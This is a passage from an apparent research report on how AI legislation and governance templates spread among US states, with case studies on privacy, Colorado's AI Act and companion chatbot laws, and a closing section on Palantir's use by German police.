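Later data show a sharper divide between states. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, part of a Brookings Institution series on state AI bills, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 bills to find which combinations of state characteristics went with many or few bills. A young population with a Democratic-leaning electorate went with many bills, as did high income with a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning electorates went with few bills, as did older populations combined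 with low income or a Republican governor. The analysis does not account for what other states had done, so it can identify likely early movers but not the states that followed them.

New York had introduced the most AI legislation but Texas had passed the most, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, the first part of the series. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that richer and better-educated states had more failed bills. Legislatures had passed 38.6% of the bills on governance, which mostly set up institutions, but only 15.5% of those on transparency, such as rules on deepfakes and chatbots. They attribute the difference to low ideological resistance to institution-building, which is plausible, but their data do not test it.

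In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues followed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. They found that whether a bill reached a floor vote depended mainly on its referral to a specialist committee, and whether it then became law depended mainly on support from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and followed bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that support from both parties was easier to get in the early years, when neither party owned the issue, and became harder to get as bills moved from studying AI to regulating it.

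### What the bill counts include

These studies give different totals for AI bills because they count different things. Most of them use a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, researchers at the university found that nearly 400 of the database's roughly 1,500 entries had nothing to do with AI. Removing those entries left 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law.

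*Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) used keywords to find 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. A language model then sorted them by purpose, and people checked its work. It classed 61.7% as regulatory and about a quarter as purely procedural, meaning they only set up task forces, studies or reports. The remaining 13% or so promote AI.

The choice of keywords matters a great deal. The University of Denver, where Langehennig works, runs a tracker of AI bills. Its developers tested their keywords on about 650 hand-checked bills and dropped 36 terms that were too general, including "bias" and "token", according to the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*.

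A "regulatory" bill also does not have to bind companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), only 30.1% of the AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked that year set obligations for industry. Some of the rest probably cover how state agencies use AI. A count of all AI bills therefore overstates how many states are moving towards a common rule for developers. For example, two states can each pass a law creating an AI task force without agreeing on any rule that a later federal law would have to copy or override.

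### When a common cause looks like copying

Studies disagree on whether a state's neighbours influence its adoption of AI laws. UC Davis reports a preliminary finding that a state is more likely to enact AI laws when its neighbours have. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) finds that economic capacity and professional institutions explain adoption, but geographic proximity does not. Even if the UC Davis finding holds, neighbouring states may have responded to the same problem at the same time without influencing each other.

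California and New York passed laws in 2025 on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, and 14 states did so in the first half of 2026 (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). Most of the new laws build on the first two, which suggests copying. But legislators everywhere were hearing the same worries about children, and President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, which may have steered states towards the subject. These two factors could have produced a wave of laws in 2026 even if California and New York had done nothing, though the laws might have looked different.

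The number of states with a law can follow an S-shaped curve even if no state copies another. Suppose a problem grows everywhere and each state ignores what the others do. If the chance that a state without a law passes one is 2% in the first year, then 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 50% in the next five, on average 1 state has a law after the first year, then 3, 9, 19, 32 and 41. A logistic model would fit these numbers well. If the problem reaches one region first, the laws will also cluster there without any copying.

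*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) uses mathematical models to compare governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that also learn from one another. The two models produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

One popular method can make independent adoption look like copying. It takes pairs of states and tests whether one moves towards the other's policy. Suppose rich states adopt a policy early and poorer states adopt it later, each for its own reasons. Every late adoption brings a poorer state closer to the rich ones, so states appear to be copying rich states. Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* demonstrates this error with simulations and proposes counting only pairs in which one state still has something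 to copy from the other. *Regulating AI in State Governments* also uses pairs of states, so its finding on economic capacity is open to the same error unless its model includes such a correction.

### What it would take to tell them apart

The ideal study would find states that adopted a policy early for reasons unrelated to conditions in the states that might follow. Elections can provide such cases. DellaVigna and Kim compared states before and after one party won the governorship and both legislative chambers. Since 1990, winning that control has added about two percentage points to a state's yearly chance of adopting a policy that suits the winning party. Between 1950 and 1989 it had no such effect.

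That comparison shows the effect of party control within a state. To study diffusion, researchers would also have to check whether neighboring states became more likely to adopt the policy. Comparing states in the same year would keep them from mistaking the effect of a new product or federal order that affects every state for diffusion. None of the studies of AI laws described here does this, and doing so would require many more adoptions than the 27 laws in Parinandi and colleagues' data.

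States' reactions to setbacks elsewhere would also be informative. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and cut it back sharply in 2026, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such protections across the states that year. If the states that gave up were mainly those that had modelled their bills on that state's law, Colorado's influence would be the likelier explanation. If all states gave up at about the same rate, federal pressure or industry lobbying would be more likely. Comparing the wording of bills can also show whether legislators worked from another state's text, which statistics on adoption dates cannot.

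### Germany and Australia

There seems to be little comparable quantitative work on the German Länder or the Australian states. One obstacle is that there are so few governments. With DellaVigna and Kim's measure, the clearest case of clustering for an Australian state would be a policy shared by two of the other seven governments, both of them its closest neighbours. That would happen by chance once in 21 times, compared with about once in 500 in the American example above. Researchers could get stronger evidence by pooling many policies, but they would need a database of state laws and adoption dates like the American ones.

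Australian and German states often decide together. When Australian ministers agree on a national framework for AI, as they did in June 2024, similar state rules can follow without any state copying another. The same goes for German Länder that order from one framework contract. A dataset of adoption dates would have to record these agreements, or researchers would mistake joint decisions for one state leading and the others following.

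## Comparisons of the wording of bills, school guidance and purchasing rules

If two legislatures write the same forty-word sentence, it is very likely that one copied the other or both copied a third document. Researchers usually need dates or an acknowledgement to tell which.

### How software finds copied text

Researchers often start from a model bill, a template that a company or advocacy group writes for legislators to introduce. They collect as many real bills as they can and use software to search them for passages from the template. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) summarises this approach. Newer software can also compare meaning by converting each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can catch paraphrases that a comparison of letters would miss.

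Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied the letter-based method to AI legislation in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. They gathered 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 in the states and 240 in Congress. They split the bills into sentences, dropped those under ten words, and compared the rest with the sentences of three model bills. Two sentences counted as a match at 80% similarity, and a bill counted as "highly similar" to a model bill if it matched at least ten of the model bill's sentences.

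The score depends on how many characters somebody would have to delete and insert to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / (combined length of the two sentences)

If a drafter replaces 20 characters of a 100-character sentence with 20 different ones, the change counts as 20 deletions and 20 insertions, and the similarity between the two versions is 1 − 40/200, or 80%. A drafter can therefore rewrite about a fifth of a sentence and still leave a match. When one sentence is longer, the software compares the shorter one with the best-fitting part of the longer one, so it also matches sentences that a drafter has extended.

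Two bills can score high and still differ in legal effect, because adding the word "not" to a 100-character sentence leaves the score above 95%. Stock legal phrases can cause accidental matches, especially with a long template, and the ten-sentence minimum reduces these. The method can also miss copied sections in the 245 longest bills, which Pham and colleagues shortened to the passages around AI-related keywords, keeping 23% of the words on average.

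### Few AI bills follow a template

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, wrote the longest of the three templates, the Online Civil Rights Act. Workday, a large human resources software company, reportedly wrote another and promoted it to legislators. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies.

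| Model bill | Became public | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Together that is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample. Many of the 1,804 bills deal with deepfakes, schools or task forces, so the 319 on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems might be a fairer comparison. Even if all 25 belonged to that group, they would make up less than 8% of it. Few of the 25 are likely to have become law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites a count in which 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills passed in 2025, only 26 of them regulating AI companies directly. At that overall pass rate of 12%, about three of the 25 would have passed.

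The number of bills resembling the Workday template fell from five in 2024 to one in 2025, counting only through mid-April. In March 2024 journalists at The Record, a news site, published the template's text and showed how closely several state bills followed it. Pham and colleagues think this coverage and the campaign against the template may partly explain the drop. The shorter count for 2025 cannot fully explain it, because bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee's template rose from three to five over the same period. If publicity did cause the decline, a template can lose its influence quickly while it exists only in bills and no agency or company has built anything around it.

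The dates also make it unclear who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resemble the Workday text, which nobody outside the company and the legislatures is known to have had at the time. Pham and colleagues point out that Workday may have shared it privately with legislators, or may have drawn on those bills when writing it. The Lawyers' Committee's template appeared in December 2023, but four similar bills also date from that year. Some of them may have gained the shared wording later, since the comparison used each bill's latest version, but some may just as well have been sources for the template.

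Five of the twelve bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee's template were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, follows it almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the template was the bill's explicit foundation. The Lawyers' Committee could take its text to Congress without waiting for any state to pass it. If a federal AI law resembles earlier state laws, that will not by itself prove that Congress followed the states, because the same organisation may have supplied the text for both.

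### Copying between states

Finding bills that copy another state's law requires comparing bills with one another, because a search for three templates would miss them. Kim compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech. Much of the similarity was within states, where legislators reintroduced their own failed bills in later sessions and introduced duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states often used similar rhetoric, but Kim found only limited reuse of one state's text in another state's later sessions. Kim attributes much of the similarity to legislative routine and political signalling.

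The summary of a 2026 conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, more bluntly describes copying across states as rare and mostly confined to definitions. Like the thesis, the paper covers more than 600 bills from the same years, so it probably uses the same data and should not count as an independent finding. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are an exception, as their wording is nearly identical.

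Shared definitions are short but useful to a later national lawmaker. A definition determines which systems and companies a law covers, so a company that knows whether one state's law covers it can easily tell whether the next state's law does too. But shared definitions are weak evidence that one state influenced another, because drafters in any state can take them from the same federal statute.

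States can influence each other without copying words. A legislator can take an idea from another state and have the local drafting office write it in the state's own style, which text comparison would miss. Its results are therefore closer to a minimum estimate of influence, and the low numbers for AI bills are mainly evidence against the claim that states have been converging on a common legal text.

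### School guidance and an outside template

State education departments can issue guidance on AI without a vote in the legislature, and copying is much easier to find in this guidance. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, none of it legally binding. The common source was often a toolkit of ready-made text from TeachAI, an initiative that the education nonprofit Code.org helped to launch. Wyoming's guidance reproduces the TeachAI template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, almost as many as cite the main federal student privacy law.

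Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 ten-word phrases that documents share. The phrases overlap, so the count can make the copying look more extensive than it is. A copied 100-word passage contains 91 of them, and 69 such passages would produce the total. A comparison of meaning found 88 almost identical sentences. Neither measure shows who copied from whom, but where a state's text matches a template that an outside organisation publishes for others to copy, the state almost certainly copied the template.

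The states learned less from one another. Twenty-one of the 36 documents cite other states, 61 times in total, but they adopt something from the other state's material in only eight of those citations. Wisconsin, for instance, presents a passage as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's implementation roadmap. The other 53 citations are footnotes, entries in reference lists or suggestions for further reading.

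Oregon, Washington and North Carolina published guidance early and are among the most cited states. California published second, in September 2023, but only four states cite it, so publishing early and having a large population did not make its guidance the model for others. The first author, Shahan Ali Memon, also coauthored Washington's guidance, which is a reason for caution about these figures.

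Some of the similarity does not come from copying. Thirty-five of the 36 documents cover data privacy and academic integrity, and every school system is subject to the same federal privacy law. States in the same region did not share more sources than states far apart. Party control of the legislature also did not predict which equity and responsible-use topics the guidance covers, whereas DellaVigna and Kim found that it strongly predicts which laws a state adopts. The sample is small, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

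Much less is known about what happens in schools. Memon and colleagues cite Gallup surveys from 2026 in which 59% of educators reported using AI for school work, while 18% had received formal guidance from their administrators. Many teachers in states that copied the TeachAI template may never have seen it. The template does not seem to have stopped the content from changing. Eight documents now cover AI companions, most of them released or updated in 2026. An education department can easily rewrite a PDF, so shared guidance of this kind does almost nothing to lock states into its wording.

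### Purchasing templates for American local governments

Purchasing rules can be harder to change, because suppliers also adapt to them. In 2023 staff of the City of San José in California asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. According to GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, the city then invited other public bodies to work with it, and about 50 attended the first meeting that November. In March 2024 the group published a model AI policy, a set of questions for suppliers called the AI FactSheet, and other templates. It also offers a vendor agreement, a legal addendum that adds the coalition's requirements to a contract.

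The coalition grew quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of whose authors worked for San José, counted more than 150 member agencies in March 2024, and the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported over 850 in August 2025. A later news report on ArcaMax puts the figure at 900 or more, including some in Canada, the United Kingdom and Spain. These figures are for membership, and an agency can join without adopting anything. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* sets a target of 100 agencies using the templates.

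The policies themselves are better evidence of adoption. The coalition invites agencies to ["borrow, edit, and adopt"](GovAI Coalition) its texts, and some say they did. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) of Dripping Springs, a small city in Texas, states that it "follows a model created by the GovAI Coalition". The table compares the coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) with the policies of two Californian cities, Culver City and Sacramento, whose wording shows that they also borrowed from the coalition.

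| Clause on | Model policy | Culver City | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "assess and manage risks and values" | "assess and manage risks" | "assess, manage, and mitigate risks" |
| Permitted uses | "legitimate" purposes | "legitimate" purposes | "authorized" purposes |
| Retiring systems | "sunset" procedures | "sunset" procedures | Not in the list |
| Other rules to follow | Laws "and existing agency policies" | Laws "and existing agency policies" | Laws only |

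Culver City's drafters replaced the template's placeholder for "agency" with "City" but left "existing agency policies" at the end, so they are very unlikely to have written the text independently. Sacramento's text differs more from the template, but its clauses come in the same order. Neither city's text includes the template's reference to "values". Either both cities cut it or they worked from a different version, so agencies that copied the template at different times may now have different rules.

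Some of the shared text came from the federal government. A footnote in an earlier version of the GovAI Coalition template takes the definition of AI from a federal statute, and Culver City and Sacramento both use the same opening words, "a machine-based system that can". Another footnote takes the definition of an AI system from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A city that copied that version kept the federal wording after the order was revoked, so local adoption can preserve a national standard as well as create one.

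The FactSheet went furthest towards becoming a de facto national standard. The GovAI Coalition planned to settle it by majority vote of the members present and left formal adoption to each agency. The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* requires suppliers to provide technical documentation and gives the FactSheet as an example. More than 300 public bodies have used it, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), and suppliers must complete one to join the coalition.

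Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 FactSheets completed by suppliers and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them. Sixteen of the 39 got the top score for explaining what the product is for, but 22 got the lowest score for describing the training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier said only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images".

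The interviews suggest why suppliers gave little detail on the form. The coalition publishes completed forms, so suppliers treated them partly as advertising and feared that competitors would read anything more detailed. Many also build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it. The coalition checks mainly that the answers are complete. San José started the coalition because it lacked information on training data and performance. Hundreds of public bodies now ask the same 23 questions, but many still lack that information.

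A national lawmaker could replace the form with little loss, since suppliers would only have to answer different questions. The coalition's shared contracts could matter more. By August 2025 members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which work much like the framework contract of Bavaria's police. Comparing the text of policies would not reveal that a supplier had spread through such contracts.

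### From New South Wales to a national framework

In Australia, New South Wales has required its agencies to assess AI projects under its AI Assurance Framework since March 2022. In June 2024, the federal government and all eight states and self-governing territories agreed on a common text, the national framework, which has broader formal support than any of the American templates.

Both frameworks use "assurance" to mean checking an AI system against ethical principles and recording the result, and both include fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability among those principles. New South Wales used five principles, starting with community benefit. The national framework uses the eight AI Ethics Principles that the federal government published in 2019. These add headings such as contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision. New South Wales wrote a self-assessment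 for project teams to fill in, while the national framework describes good practice and leaves the procedure to each government.

On wording alone, the main source of the national framework is an earlier federal document. New South Wales may still have contributed the idea of a formal assessment, since it had used one for two years and was among the governments that agreed on the text. Governments can borrow a procedure without copying its wording, so records of the ministers' discussions would be better evidence of this influence.

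Agreeing on a text does not guarantee that agencies follow it, as the missing risk assessment of Queensland's phone-detection cameras showed.

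## Four US technology laws that started in one or two states

California passed the first state law on data breaches in 2002, and all fifty states had one by 2018. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, but most states that acted later followed Virginia's weaker law. No other state enacted a copy of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. New York and California passed the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and fourteen more states had passed their own by July 2026.

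| Subject | First law | States with a law | Main model | General federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach notification | California, 2002 | 45 by 2009, 50 by 2018 | California | None |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | 23 or 24 by late 2026 | Virginia, 2021 | None; bills failed in 2022 and 2024 |
| High-risk AI systems | Colorado, 2024 | 1, replaced in 2026 | None | None |
| Companion chatbots | New York and California, 2025 | 16 by July 2026 | New York and California | None by July 2026 |

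### Data breach notification

Under California's law, a company that holds computerised data on Californians must tell them if an intruder obtains, for example, their names together with unencrypted social security numbers. The duty applies wherever the company is based.

California's data breach notification law took effect in July 2003, but no other state followed until 2005. In February of that year ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, disclosed that it had sold some to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people it had a clear legal duty to inform. Attorneys general in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the company notified about 145,000 people across the country. Other states began passing their own laws within weeks. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one, and all 50 did by 2018.

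This is better evidence of influence than the order of adoption alone. Without California's law, ChoicePoint might have told nobody about its breach, and legislators elsewhere would have had less reason to act. But several other large breaches became public in 2005, so the states were also responding to a shared problem.

The later laws kept California's basic duty to notify people of a breach but changed its terms. Many let a company skip the notice if it judges that the breach is unlikely to cause harm, an exception California does not make. Deadlines and the types of data covered also differ. Companies can often avoid sorting customers by state, because sending everyone affected the same letter costs little more.

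Congress has considered general bills on data breach notification since 2005 without passing one. In 2009 it added a notification rule for health data that allows stricter state laws. Companies wanted a general federal law to override the state ones, but in 2015 a group of 47 attorneys general asked Congress to preserve state authority. A federal law would also have added less once most Americans already had a right to be told about breaches. Shipan and Volden called this the pressure valve effect in their work on smoking laws.

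### Consumer privacy

California's legislature passed its privacy law in response to a proposed ballot measure, and voters strengthened the law through another measure in 2020. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate who supported the 2020 measure, predicted it would "sweep the country", according to the news site The Markup.

In 2021, Virginia became the second state to pass a comprehensive consumer privacy law. Its chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft (Feathers and Ng 2022, *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*). Reuters reported in *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years.

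Under the Virginia model, people can see, correct, delete and export their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies need consent to process sensitive data. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, whereas California has a dedicated enforcement agency and lets people sue over data breaches. Color of Change, a civil rights group that campaigns for stricter laws, objects in *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) that laws on the Virginia model let companies collect whatever data they disclose in their privacy policies.

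Industry groups promoted Virginia's privacy law as a model for other states. In the 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021, Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two industry groups. One of those groups, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, asked Hawaii's legislators to drop a bill that departed too far from Virginia's law. Another association urged Minnesota to "mirror" Virginia's law.

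California's law also influenced states that did not copy it. In late 2019, a lawyer for technology companies in California called Kirk Cullimore, a Utah state senator. The lawyer's clients found the California law burdensome, and he suggested that Utah pass a more business-friendly one. He sent draft language, which Cullimore introduced, and Utah enacted a law in March 2022 after two years of further lobbying and changes.

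The effect of the lobbying is hard to measure because many states do not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they worked on. Virginia's text may also have spread because it was available and had few competitors. Marsden said of his own bill that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything", and Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that argued for stronger protections at Utah's public hearings. The industry groups also accepted different texts in different states. According to Color of Change, a Montana senator discovered that lobbyists were pushing Utah's weaker version in his state while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland.

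CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, four of them new in 2026: Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counts 24. The difference is probably Florida. Its law mostly covers very large companies, and some lists leave it out. Privacy laws have spread more slowly than breach laws, which 46 states had eight years after California passed its own.

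The four new laws are "largely Virginia-style", according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), and all of them leave enforcement to the attorney general. But Alabama's law applies to companies that handle the data of more than 25,000 residents, while Oklahoma's threshold is 100,000. Louisiana borrowed a revenue threshold from California, and Vermont requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

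Whether these laws amount to a national standard depends on how much variation the term allows. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds more similarities than differences. CCIA calls the same laws a growing patchwork, but it wants a federal framework, which gives it a reason to stress the differences.

States have also kept changing their laws. From January 2027, Delaware's will cover companies that handle the data of 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists Virginia itself among the states that have tightened their laws. How the laws are enforced has changed much less. As of 2025, California's was still the only general state privacy law that let consumers sue at all, according to Color of Change.

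Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the main rights in California's privacy law to all its US customers, but many other companies offered them only to Californians. Websites can sort users by state, so offering different privacy rights in different states costs less than building different car engines.

California probably had more effect on Congress than on the wording of other states' laws. In 2022 a federal bill would have created national privacy rights and displaced most state privacy laws. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and the bill never reached a floor vote. A 2024 bill that would have broadly preempted state laws also failed. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes some of these failures to lawmakers from California and other states who opposed preempting their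 own states' laws.

Republicans introduced another bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. At a hearing in June they argued for one national standard, while Democrats objected to removing stronger state protections. California has about an eighth of the seats in the House, so its members can help block a federal law that would override stronger state laws, even when few other states have copied California's. A small state that acts first has much less power to do this.

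### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's act covered "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers of these systems and the organisations using them had to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The organisations using them also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act on 17 May 2024 but warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime", and soon afterwards he formed a working group to propose revisions. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, so they postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The federal Justice Department moved to join the case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and the state agreed not to enforce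 the act for the time being.

The legislature then replaced it within two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced the new bill on 1 May, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1 on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May.

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), companies must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company must explain it within 30 days. The person affected can ask for wrong data to be corrected and, as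 far as commercially reasonable, for a human to review the decision.

Businesses also want more time to comply with the replacement. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules.

Legislators in other states tried to follow Colorado's original act. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* lists Texas and South Carolina among those states, but R Street is a think tank that opposes such laws and may count loose resemblances as copies. Texas passed a much narrower act in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed a bill close to Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

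Several things probably worked against the act. Criticism from Colorado's own governor gave opponents in other states an argument to use. Because the start date kept moving, nobody could observe whether the law reduced discrimination or what it cost. It also applied to many industries at once, which gave it many opponents. Federal pressure explains less of the early failures, because President Trump issued his order against state AI laws in December 2025, after the Virginia veto and the narrowing of the Texas bill. The order may have discouraged bills in 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists it among the concerns behind the repeal, along with the European Union's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own AI Act.

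The delays also made the act easier to abandon. Some companies had spent money preparing, but none had had to comply, so the state had no established practice to undo. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

### Companion chatbots

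New York enacted its companion chatbot law in May 2025, and California followed in October. Both laws define AI companions as systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for and remembering past details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. They require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have safety protocols. California also requires operators to shield minors from sexual content and remind them to take breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

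Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026. Of the fourteen states that passed one by July, six were under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control, according to Brennen. This is unusual because party now strongly predicts which states adopt a policy. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states, perhaps because Brennen also includes laws that are only similar to the companion laws.

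All twelve companion bot laws require operators to remind users that they are talking to AI. Some states require a reminder every three hours for all users, and others require one every hour for minors. All twelve laws also require protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

The laws differ more in which chatbots they cover and what they require for minors. Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, even if the developer didn't design it as a companion. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion bot if it could foreseeably have certain harmful interactions with them. Republican-backed bills more often include strong age verification and parental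 oversight. So a company that complies with California's law may still have to change its product for Connecticut or Iowa.

Colorado passed its chatbot law in the same session in which it replaced its AI Act, according to the state's legislative summary, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026). Under the same federal pressure, legislators added duties on chatbots while removing duties on high-risk systems. Chatbot laws cover one kind of product and address a harm that parents readily understand, and Trump's order made an exception for child safety. This suggests that a law's subject affects its prospects more than the state's general willingness to regulate AI does.

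Character.AI, a large companion chatbot company, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 everywhere in November 2025, before most of these laws existed. It also faced lawsuits from parents, so the state laws were at most one of the reasons.

The SAFE BOTs Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The bill resembles the state laws, but this is weak evidence that Congress would copy them, because a disclosure rule is an obvious first response to the problem.

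### Whether the four laws are typical

California's privacy law shows that the first state to act can prompt others to legislate even if they do not copy its text. Four cases cannot show how often this happens, particularly since lawyers and journalists mostly write about laws that spread or failed conspicuously.

None of the four has led to a general federal law, although about half of the state policies in Connor and Clauset's data became national. Three of the four are recent, which explains part of the difference. People also tend to remember differing state laws when Congress has left them in place.

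Congress did act on spam. By 2003, more than thirty states had laws on unsolicited email. That September, California passed one of the strictest, which would have required the recipient's consent for most commercial email from 1 January 2004. In December, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act. It allowed such email until the recipient opted out, and it overrode most of the state rules on the day California's were due to start. States kept their power to punish false or deceptive messages. The early state laws led to a weaker federal law that limited what states could require, which is the defensive preemption that DeShazo and Freeman describe.

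Laws that hardly spread are also easy to overlook. Illinois's 2008 law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data lets individuals sue. Texas followed in 2009 and Washington in 2017, but both left enforcement to the attorney general. Many states later included rules on biometric data in their general privacy laws, so regulation of biometric data spread further than the individual right to sue.

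A fairer test would choose first laws before anyone knows which will spread. Among the less famous AI laws, New York's 2025 algorithmic pricing law requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. Connecticut and Nebraska passed laws on AI-enabled pricing in 2026, while Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on prices and wages. Nevada and Illinois restricted AI in mental health care, and Colorado did so in 2026. Montana's "right to compute" law requires restrictions on computing to be narrow and serve a compelling government interest. R Street lists four other states that were considering such a law.

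All three ideas attracted some interest elsewhere, but none is known to have spread as fast as the chatbot laws. Even this small sample probably overstates how often laws spread, because most of it comes from a list R Street made of AI policies it considers contagious or wants states to adopt. Brennen counted 159 AI laws passed by states in 2025, and a proper test would follow every one that was the first of its kind.

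## Case study: police data analysis in the German Länder

Colorado could replace its AI Act easily because no company had yet had to comply with it. In Germany, police forces bought a data analysis system, and in some cases used it for years, before their parliaments settled the rules for it. Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg all chose the American company Palantir as their supplier between 2017 and 2025. More than half of Germany's population lives in these four Länder. The other twelve have no such contract with Palantir.

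### What the software does

A German police force keeps its information in several systems built up over decades. *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), a written answer from the state's interior ministry to its parliament, describes the systems in Baden-Württemberg. One records the incidents officers deal with, including the people who were merely present. Another holds the files of complex investigations and the links between people, places and objects. A third contains criminal records, wanted notices, prison data, fingerprints and DNA profiles. Officers also receive messages from other forces about serial offenders and urgent threats.

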